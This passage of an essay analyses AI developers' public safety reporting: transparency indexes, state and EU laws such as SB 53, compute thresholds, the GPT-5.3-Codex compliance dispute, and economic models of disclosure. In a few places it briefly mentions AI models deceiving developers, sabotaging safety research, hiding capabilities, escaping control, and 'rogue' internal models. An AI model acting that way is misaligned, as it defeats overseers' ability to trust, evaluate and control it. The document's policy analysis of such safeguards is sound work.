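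Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's openness mostly reflects the priority it gives to transparency, not industry-wide pressures. The range of scores, from 14 to 95, supports this conclusion, since a strong norm would make the scores more similar. IBM's 95 also shows that secrecy isn't technically necessary, although IBM doesn't compete to build the strongest model and so probably has less to hide from rivals.

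Two of their other findings fit this conclusion less well. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so their customers presumably influence how much they disclose. The team also scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these firms share an incentive to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. A wish not to look worse than one's peers is a pressure on the industry, and roughly what a weak norm would produce.

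The index is also evidence against a settled habit. Among the six companies included every year, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. Even allowing for the new indicators, a settled habit should produce more stable scores. If openness depends on a company's priorities, it can disappear when they change, so Meta's long report on Muse Spark does not guarantee a similar report on its next model.

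### Reports that readers cannot compare

Even if every developer published on time, readers would struggle to tell whose model was safer. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) bases the Free Systems trading cards on 22 model and system cards and their supporting documents, about 476,000 words in all. Some of the model and system cards consist largely of capability scores, while others give much more space to safety tests or to the decision to release. The number of quantitative tests ranges from a handful to dozens. Two companies that use the same benchmark may still pick different subsets of its tasks, give the model different tools or let it reason for different lengths of time, and any of these can change the score.

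Stanford's separate *AI Index* for 2026 finds that nearly all the leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on safety and fairness benchmarks is patchy. Companies have a reason to run the same capability tests as their rivals, because customers want to know which model performs best. There is no such competition on safety, so each company can choose its own tests, including ones on which it does well.

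Even one company's safety results can't always be compared with each other. Google DeepMind gives the safety results for Gemini 3.5 Flash only as changes from Gemini 3 Flash. On its main test of written answers, the change is -3.9%, apparently a fall in the share of answers that break the rules. The model card does not give the starting share, so the fall could be from 5% to 1.1% or from 40% to 36.1%. Google also warns that the results are not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards because it has since improved the tests.

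This variety has a fair defence. Campsie and colleagues accept that companies often write their own tests because the existing ones no longer measure the risks that matter, and models now score so high on several familiar benchmarks that small differences mean little. If every developer had used the same questions for two years, models might have learned the answers. OpenAI's Bio-Probe avoids this problem.

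The variety among reports is still bad for a norm, because critics have no standard for judging a thin report. In 2025 they could point to a missing card and count how many weeks late it was. It would be much harder to show that a 90-page report left out an important test, because developers have never agreed on which tests a report must include. The White House list names only kinds of evaluation, and companies choose the tests.

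## The view that law is replacing custom

Critics of a thin safety report have no agreed standard to judge it by, but a legislature can set one. California did so in September 2025, New York in December and Illinois in July 2026, and the European Union already had its own rules. People who stress these laws think the dispute over Rein's claim is out of date. They say developers published safety reports voluntarily for almost three years, some became lax about it, and governments then made it mandatory.

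California's legislators gave much the same account in the findings that open SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, had expanded it into a transparency measure in July 2025. According to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, the new provisions drew on the work of an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom.

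The law grew out of the custom of publishing system cards and model cards, and a developer can comply by including the required information in one. Companies that already published good cards therefore had little to change.

### What SB 53 requires

The Act applies to a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenue, together with its affiliates, of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

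Every frontier developer must publish a "transparency report" for each new frontier model, but only large developers must include safety results. A small company's report only has to give the company's website and a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on using it. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, what they found, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework.

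The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The list does not include helping a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack.

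SB 53 requires reporting on a narrower range of subjects than the companies promised the White House in 2023. It does not require results on performance limits, bias or adversarial testing unless they bear on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's test results on mental health and Anthropic's assessment of model welfare are still voluntary. A large developer could probably comply in ten pages, so California law can't explain most of a 319-page card.

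The Act is stricter about timing. A developer must publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Under that rule, Google could not have called Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and published a card three weeks later, and xAI could not have waited six weeks to publish one for Grok 4, provided that both models used enough computation to be covered. The same definition applies to a staged launch such as Gemini 4 Carbon's, so if outside customers could use a covered model for their own work in October, the report was due then.

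A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Companies may seldom need to redact a transparency report, though, because the Act requires only summaries, and a company can leave a fact out of a summary without redacting anything.

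The ban on misleading statements probably matters more. Developers may not say anything materially untrue or misleading about the catastrophic risks of their frontier models or how they manage those risks. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban gives readers some reason to trust what a card contains, but it also means that each sentence a company adds voluntarily could create legal risk.

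A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement or breaks its own framework, among other things. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers also have a duty to publish, but the penalty clause does not mention them, so they face no fine under it if they don't. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. For Google the amount is trivial, and the embarrassment of being sued by the state would hurt the company far more than the fine.

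SB 53 also covers safety incidents and the internal use of models, but that information goes to the state and not to the public.

### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), as amended, closely follows California's SB 53 but also sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies whole passages of SB 53. Its engrossed version, which may differ in detail from the signed Act, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, the same revenue threshold and the same list of contents for a report.

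Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires an annual independent audit, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. Under the engrossed text, the auditor sees unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report.

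| Law | Applies from | When a report on a new model is due | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Audit duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | By release, to the public | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | By release, to the public | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 | By release, to the public | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Annual, by an independent third party |
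| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | By release, to the AI Office, which may accept an interim report and allow 15 more working days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No annual audit, but the Code usually calls for outside evaluation |

The Illinois start dates come from another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the fines come from a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The engrossed text gives no later date for reports on new models, so that duty presumably starts in 2027. But the reports must summarise assessments that developers make under their frameworks, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028. Any gap will make little difference to companies that already have a framework for California.

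The European rules differ from the American ones in who gets to read the report. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a full model report in which they describe their tests and safeguards and justify their decision to release the model. They may redact this version only where national security law requires it.

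The public is entitled to much less. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information from it. They need not publish one for a model that is about as safe as one they have already dealt with.

Law could therefore replace public reporting with private reporting. A company that has sent everything to EU regulators can argue that a competent authority has checked its work and that publishing it would only help competitors. So far the leading developers have not used the European rules in this way. For instance, more than a year after the European duties began, Google published over 90 pages on Gemini 4 Argon. Still, the EU rules are not a simple gain for public reporting.

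Fines are the other big difference. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. An American developer with European customers therefore has far more reason to fear European regulators than Californian ones, but most of what it must report to the Europeans is confidential.

### The computation threshold

SB 53's duty to report on a release depends on whether the model counts as a frontier model. Kaplan (2026) wrote on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to an OpenAI proposal to limit AI development by a measure called pretraining loss, not writing about SB 53. Some of the models below that threshold set new performance records,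 according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

Kaplan's figure and SB 53 seem to count training in similar enough ways that most of the 2026 Claude models fall outside the law's definition. SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Kaplan had meant only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, many of the models could still have crossed the threshold in later stages. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes those stages. The post also quotes Anthropic's statement that in many cases the models used "considerably less".

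The statutory count may leave out some computation. A developer can train a very large model, keep it for internal use, and have it generate the training data for a smaller model that it then sells. SB 53 does not mention computation used to produce training data or to train a "teacher" model, so on a literal reading the smaller model's count starts with its own training run. The count for a modified version of an existing model, however, includes the original's computation, so a company can't stay below the threshold by releasing a model in small steps.

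SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a report on most of the Claude models it released in 2026, though it probably did for the largest. Commenting on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable were trained with more than 10^26 operations, that Opus 5.5 probably was too, and that several earlier Opus models were trained with fewer. If he is right, the law required reports on Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, but not on some of the models released between them. These are an outsider's estimates, and Kaplan warned that public estimates of the computation behind Claude have usually been too high.

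As long as Anthropic has trained at least one model above the threshold, SB 53 also requires it to have a safety framework for its frontier models and to follow it. The law's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk from frontier models, so a misleading claim about the biology tests on a smaller model might not violate SB 53, though other laws against deception could apply.

Outsiders can't easily check whether SB 53 requires a report for a particular model. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model. SB 53 improves on this by replacing the company's judgement with a threshold for training computation, but only the company knows how much computation it used, and transparency reports don't have to include that figure. If a company releases a model without a report, outsiders can't tell whether it broke the law or used too little computation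 for the law to apply.

A lower threshold would cover more models, but it already faces vocal opposition. An Anthropic-backed federal proposal would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. He puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Kaplan's disclosure undermines that comparison, at least for most Claude models. The concern about small companies remains, because cheaper computing will bring more of them over any fixed threshold. Better algorithms will also let capable models stay below it, so a fixed threshold can end up burdening small companies while missing dangerous models.

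California's legislators foresaw some of this and required the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions so that they still fit frontier models. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. It can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays until the legislature changes it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also announced steps towards mandatory safety standards.

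Kaplan's figures are evidence against the view that law has replaced custom. Anthropic reported on many models that SB 53 did not cover, so the statute cannot be the reason for those reports. The reporting was not purely voluntary, however. Many of the same models may exceed the European threshold, and using one reporting process for every release is probably easier than checking each time whether California requires a report. But a developer that wanted to publish as little as SB 53 allowed could have published far less than Anthropic did.

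### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first launch classed as High risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. In the system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI acknowledged that there was no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and stated that the classification activated "the associated safeguards".

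According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI's framework requires special protections for models with High cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have put these protections in place before the release. It said this breached SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks.

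OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra protections are needed only when High cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had judged from indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

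Critics disputed both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor had already outperformed other models at completing tasks on its own. It added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

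The text of SB 53 gives some support to that last point. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the system card changed the rule, OpenAI had to meet that requirement, but it had nothing to republish if the card only explained what the framework had always meant. Good faith may not excuse a violation, because the exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith applies to the ban on misleading statements, not to the duty to follow the framework. A court would have to decide the meaning of a framework that OpenAI wrote.

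No court has been asked to, as far as is publicly known. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, no public action against OpenAI over the release is known. The underlying dispute continued in July, when Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for models it uses internally on a large scale.

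The attorney general's ten months of silence does not prove that the law is ineffective, since investigations take time and OpenAI may have been right. But the only visible pressure on the company came from a watchdog, an advocacy group and journalists, much as it did before SB 53. The law strengthened their argument because they could accuse OpenAI of breaking a statute as well as a promise. They also relied on documents that OpenAI had published. The Midas Project could not have made its comparison without the framework and the system card.

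### No standard for testing

The Codex dispute concerned a standard OpenAI had set for itself. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it defines dangerous capabilities, assesses them and responds to them, but it sets no thresholds and specifies no tests. A company with an undemanding framework could comply by running a few easy tests and summarising them honestly. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

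The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* repeats the researcher Steven Adler's objection that companies should not grade their own homework, and adds that they also write the grading standards. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because it is easier to dispute that a vague promise was broken. A legal duty to keep safety promises could therefore make the promises vaguer.

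Some critics think the legislature conceded too much. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill, which lost provisions including those on safety and liability. A company that must pay damages when its model causes harm has a reason to test well, whatever the statute requires it to publish. SB 53 relies instead on disclosure and a modest fine.

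The best reply comes from John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The history of safety testing supports this, since public tests soon stop being informative. If legislators had required specific tests by law in 2023, companies might still be running them and reporting excellent results that were no longer useful.

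This is a good reason not to put particular tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to have no standard at all, because a law could let a regulator or standards body update the standard. What Bailey calls a starting point is also a good one only if something follows it.

Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents as part of a broader shift from transparency to verification. In February, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal records could have established which safeguards were running when GPT-5.3-Codex went on sale. The Illinois audit, though, covers compliance with the Act, which mainly means compliance with a framework the developer wrote. An auditor can report whether a company followed its framework, but mostly not whether the framework was good enough.

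Illinois may also make reports slightly easier to compare, because the engrossed text requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format. That would make it easier to collect every developer's results in one place, although companies could still run different biology tests.

Another worry is that companies will usually disclose no more than the law requires. SB 53 encourages disclosures better than industry practice but does not require them, and a company under pressure to cut costs could reasonably question publishing 300 pages when ten would comply. The reports of autumn 2026 do not show this happening at the leading companies. But this evidence is limited, because it covers less than a year under one state's law and a company's first cuts to its reports would be hard to detect.

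### Federal preemption

Congress could also preempt the state laws, because under the US Constitution a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government.

Federal preemption of state AI laws is a real threat, but Congress has not yet enacted it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, but it can lead to lawsuits, and companies may put off spending money to comply with a law they expect a judge to strike down.

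The usual argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules would be unworkable. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois Act as an addition to "an emerging patchwork" of state laws. But California, New York and Illinois have substantially harmonised their rules for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models will operate in them anyway. Some differences remain, such as the time allowed for reporting an incident, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois. These differences make compliance less convenient, but they are hardly a reason to abolish the duty to report.

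The governors have encouraged this convergence. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed the Illinois law that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying its law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

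Federal preemption could strengthen safety reporting if the law included its own reporting duty, especially if it also fixed the computation threshold. A law that only banned state rules would leave the public with whatever companies chose to publish, since the full reports that Europe requires go to the AI Office. Developers would then be back where they were in 2025, except that each would have seen its rivals publish under a legal duty and would have to guess whether they would continue without one.

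## When firms disclose test results without being forced to

According to two economics papers from 1981, under certain conditions even a company with mediocre results will publish them without being legally required to, because buyers assume the worst about a company that stays silent. If those conditions held for AI developers, safety reporting would not need a law or a norm. Later economists relaxed the conditions one at a time and found in each case that some companies did better by withholding their results.

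### Why silence should look bad

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller of boxed apples. A box can hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number, buyers know that the seller knows, and the seller may be vague but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. The argument works even for a monopolist, which makes it relevant to frontier AI, where there are few sellers.

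Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer responds with extreme scepticism, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything.

Suppose every developer has run a safety test, and the results are spread evenly from 0, the worst, to 1, the best. Outsiders value a developer at the result it publishes. If it publishes nothing, they value it at the average result of all the silent developers. If at first only developers above 0.5 publish, the silent ones average 0.25, so a developer with 0.4 gains by publishing. Once everyone above 0.25 has published, the silent average drops to 0.125, and more developers want to publish. In general, if everyone below a threshold T is silent, their average is T/2, and every developer between T/2 and T would do better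 to publish, so no threshold above 0 is stable. Economists call this process unravelling, and it leaves only the worst developer with nothing to gain from publishing.

Grossman's strict conditions require that statements be true, that making them take almost no effort or expense, and that anyone be able to check them afterwards without expense or effort. A count of the oranges in a box meets these conditions. A doctor's research on ulcers does not, because a patient might need four years of medical school to understand it. A claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is easy to make but impossible to verify. Safety reports have both problems, since few customers can judge 16 pages on biological capabilities or check a one-line claim that a model is the company's safest yet.

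Milgrom adds that buyers must be able to tell when something is missing. If buyers can absorb only some of the data, he argues, the salesman reports the most favourable pieces, and buyers assume that whatever he left out is no better than the weakest item he reported. They can make that assumption only if they know how much data there was. Most readers can't distinguish a developer that runs forty tests and publishes the best ten from one that runs only ten and publishes them all.

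### When keeping quiet pays

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia a year later, added a cost of disclosing. Call it c. In the example, a developer with result x now gets x − c if it publishes and T/2 if it does not. The developer exactly at the threshold is indifferent, so

T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

If c is 0.1, the worst fifth of firms, those below 0.2, keep quiet. If c is 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and no firm publishes.

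According to Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia also found that the threshold depends on how precise the information is. Withholding a precise result hurts a company more, so companies disclose precise results more readily. Many AI safety tests are imprecise. OpenAI admitted in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and a company with only a rough measurement loses less by withholding it.

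Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes on these models, that disclosure does not change a company's valuation on average, so its cost is a pure loss to the company. In the example, the average valuation is 0.5 whether or not developers publish. When c is 0.1, four-fifths of developers pay the cost, and the average payoff falls to 0.42. Before seeing their results, all developers would be better off if they could commit to never publishing.

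That contradicts the earlier game illustrating Bicchieri's definition of a norm, where two rival developers did better if both published than if neither did. Which result holds depends on whether publication brings benefits that developers share. For example, Kolt and colleagues describe how a developer can revise its own safety policy after learning that another has found a new risk or capability. If these shared benefits are small, developers have more to gain from a norm of silence than from a norm of reporting.

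Jovanovic went further and concluded that the market produces more disclosure than is good for society. He did not support mandatory disclosure and recommended that governments subsidise sales made without disclosure. But he warned that his results seem to depend on special features of his model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything. A developer that chooses its own tests can mislead without saying anything false, so his conclusion is a poor guide to laws such as SB 53, although SB 53's ban on misleading statements makes his assumption a little more realistic.

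A cost is not the only thing that can stop the unravelling. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information even when its release would not affect the company's future earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't be sure the manager has any information to withhold. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran no test, and that a developer without a test has no means of proving it. Out of 200 developers, 100 have no result and are worth 0.5 on average. Of the 100 that ran the test, 100T fall below the threshold, and these average T/2. The average of the whole silent group is therefore

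(100 × 0.5 + 100T × T/2) ÷ (100 + 100T) = (1 + T²) ÷ (2 + 2T).

At the threshold this equals T, so T² + 2T = 1 and T = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Of the 100 developers with results, the 41 with the worst results keep them private, and outsiders cannot tell them apart from developers that did not test.

If p is the probability that a developer has no result, the same steps give T = √p ÷ (1 + √p). Even if p is only 1%, among developers that ran the test, the 9% with the worst results stay silent.

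The Grok 4 episode fits Dye's model rather well. While xAI said nothing, outsiders could have supposed that it had not tested for dangerous capabilities. Its adviser Dan Hendrycks then said that it had, which ruled out that innocent explanation, and xAI eventually published a model card. Public criticism may have done more than his remark to prompt the publication. Still, Dye's model suggests that a developer with bad results has a reason not to reveal even which tests it ran.

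### Readers who trust silence

The argument so far assumes that readers are suspicious and calculate well. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people reason this way. One participant, the sender, had private information and chose whether to disclose it. Another, the receiver, then had to act on the disclosure or the lack of one. The researchers also asked participants what they believed, so that they could compare each person's choices with their expectations.

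The unravelling was incomplete. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, as both their actions and their stated beliefs showed. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding was mostly not a mistake.

Suppose instead that a share s of the audience is trusting and assumes that a silent developer has an average result of 0.5, while everyone else reasons as before. A silent developer is then valued at 0.5s + (1 − s)T/2, and setting this equal to T gives T = s ÷ (1 + s). Even though publishing costs them nothing, the worst third of developers stay silent if half the audience is trusting, and the worst sixth do if one person in five is.

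Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when participants did not get repeated feedback, which suggests that people can learn to be more suspicious if they keep finding out what silent senders were hiding. The public rarely gets such feedback about AI, because outsiders usually never see the results when a developer publishes no report. Specialists are probably harder to fool than laboratory participants, and the researchers who criticised the Grok 4 launch were suspicious of the silence. But their suspicion affects a developer's income only if it reaches paying customers.

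### Who rewards a developer for publishing

In Grossman's model, buyers punish a seller's silence because they bear the loss if the product is bad. The people at greatest risk from a dangerous AI model, such as those who catch an engineered disease or whose hospital loses its computers in an attack, may never have bought anything from its developer.

The example can also include how much customers care about safety. Suppose they put a weight b on it, where 1 means that they care about the full value of the result. A developer with result x then gets bx − c from publishing and bT/2 from staying silent, so the threshold becomes T = 2c/b. With c at 0.1 and b at 1, the worst fifth of developers stay silent, as before. With b at one half, the share rises to two-fifths, and with b at one fifth, nobody publishes. A modest cost can therefore stop all reporting if customers care mainly about other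 things.

Business customers probably care more than most, since a faulty model can expose their data or embarrass them in front of their own clients. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies in its index that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the nine that sell to consumers or to both. They earned around five times as many points on average on "upstream" matters, meaning what goes into a model, including training data, labour and computing power. This is some evidence that customers can get companies to disclose more, but a bank may worry a lot about the copyright status of training data without asking whether the model could help a terrorist. The four companies also include IBM, which is not competing to build the strongest model. A big customer can also ask for test results in confidence, in which case the public doesn't see them.

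Governments both buy and regulate AI, and the threat of a law seems to have encouraged safety reporting more than the prospect of a sale. In 2023 the White House, a potential regulator, got several companies to promise safety reports. The US Defense Department, however, went ahead with its xAI contract despite the missing Grok 4 report.

Staff may matter more than either, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and can leave a company whose conduct they dislike. The evidence for this is thin, since the researchers who publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4 worked for its competitors. The evidence would be stronger if employees had criticised their own company, or if a developer had visibly lost staff over a missing report.

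Economists developed much of the theory with investors in mind, and investors would have good reason to reward a safety report if an accident could ruin the company. However, a private company's backers can ask to see the results without having them published. Insurers can do the same, and in principle they have the most direct interest because they would pay the claims.

The second half of Grossman's paper covers qualities that are too hard to describe or verify. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. Buyers then become suspicious of a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer that accepted liability for harm would send a similar signal, and its insurer would want to see the tests. SB 53 does not make developers liable for the harm their models cause, so it does little to make insurers ask for test results.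 Unlike Grossman's carmaker, a developer could also cause a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and it can't credibly promise to pay for that.

The large developers have middling scores in Wan and colleagues' index, as one would expect if the developers' audience notices a missing report but gives little credit for a thorough one.

### What publishing costs

Staff time is the most visible burden of disclosure, but it is easy to overstate. Anthropic's biology exercise with Mythos 5.2 had two tasks, each with 16 participants and a limit of 16 hours, for a total of up to 512 hours of skilled work. But Anthropic needed the result anyway to decide whether the model had reached a threshold in its safety framework, so disclosure added only the work of writing up the exercise and having the text reviewed. DeepSeek and Alibaba have no safety framework and may have no other use for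 such a test, in which case they would be doing all of that work just to publish the result.

Delaying a launch seems to hurt developers a lot, judging by what they do to avoid it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card was ready, and xAI did the same with Grok 4. Developers face some criticism for publishing a report late, but they can lose customers by delaying a launch.

The risk of litigation can discourage or encourage disclosure. A company that publishes more gives its critics more to quote, as happened to OpenAI when The Midas Project compared the GPT-5.3-Codex system card with the company's framework. Fear of liability is also one reason other makers of child-safety classifiers have published so little. But a company may also be sued for hiding bad news. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model that risk for companies whose value changes over time.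 They find that it crowds out positive disclosures, presumably because investors begin to take silence as good news. They nevertheless conclude that a stricter legal environment can be an efficient way to increase disclosure, particularly when the information is commercially sensitive. The effect of a law thus depends on whether it mainly punishes careless statements or concealment. SB 53 punishes both to some extent, but only for catastrophic risks.

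The drawback of disclosure that is hardest to measure is that it can help rivals. According to Smith's notes, a company has good reason to publish news that benefits only itself, such as progress on a technology that others can't copy, because doing so may discourage competitors. If competitors can benefit from the news too, the company tends to keep it private. Safety work is often of this second kind. Kolt and colleagues point out that a technique for aligning a model is both a safeguard and a capability, so it isn't clear how much developers should share with one another. Companies can give rivals less help by publishing a result without the method behind it, but then nobody else can repeat the test.

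Smith also describes a model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which an opponent may harm the company and is more likely to do so after good news. In some outcomes, the company discloses only moderate results. Similarly, an AI developer that publishes a thin report is not necessarily hiding something bad. It might also keep quiet about a much better way to control its models.

Private review avoids many of the drawbacks of public disclosure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers how much outside evaluators should publish after examining a developer from the inside. If they publish nothing, developers may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't judge the review, and developers face no public pressure to deal with serious concerns.

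### How well the theory fits

The theory predicts that the companies with the worst results stay silent. The Future of Life Institute's grades can't test this prediction, because the reviewers could grade only what they could find out. The developers that publish least did get the lowest marks for risk assessment, but a silent company gets a bad mark whether or not its model is dangerous.

Companies publish bad news more often than the simple models allow. OpenAI disclosed bad news about Astra's monitorability, and Anthropic disclosed that it had deliberately weakened Fable 5. Smith notes that managers in ordinary industries often disclose bad news too, and cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma showing that the standard models can't explain how often those managers forecast bad results. An embarrassing disclosure by an AI company is therefore weaker evidence of unusual idealism than it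 may seem.

Smith's explanation is that the models assume managers care only about today's share price. A manager may also want a reputation for being forthcoming. This could well apply to OpenAI, since readers have more reason to believe its flattering results for Astra if it also reports the embarrassing ones.

A developer may also publish to influence regulation. Anthropic was already issuing long reports when it called for a transparency statute in 2025. A law would require its rivals to do work it was already doing, and legislators could see from its reports that the requirement was workable. California's legislators did build on existing industry practice. Anthropic may still have been sincere, since a company can believe in a rule that also benefits it.

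OpenAI's model card for its child-abuse image classifier is harder to explain by self-interest, because it exposed a racial gap in the classifier's accuracy when rival makers were publishing almost nothing. Conviction seems at least as plausible a motive as reputation. The card also provides an unusually clean test of the unravelling argument. Any competitor with a smaller racial gap can now win customers by publishing its own figures, and buyers should suspect those that don't. If competitors still haven't published their figures in a year, their classifiers may be no better, buyers may not be asking, or the risk of criticism and lawsuits may outweigh the extra sales.

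## Whether stronger models make firms say more or less

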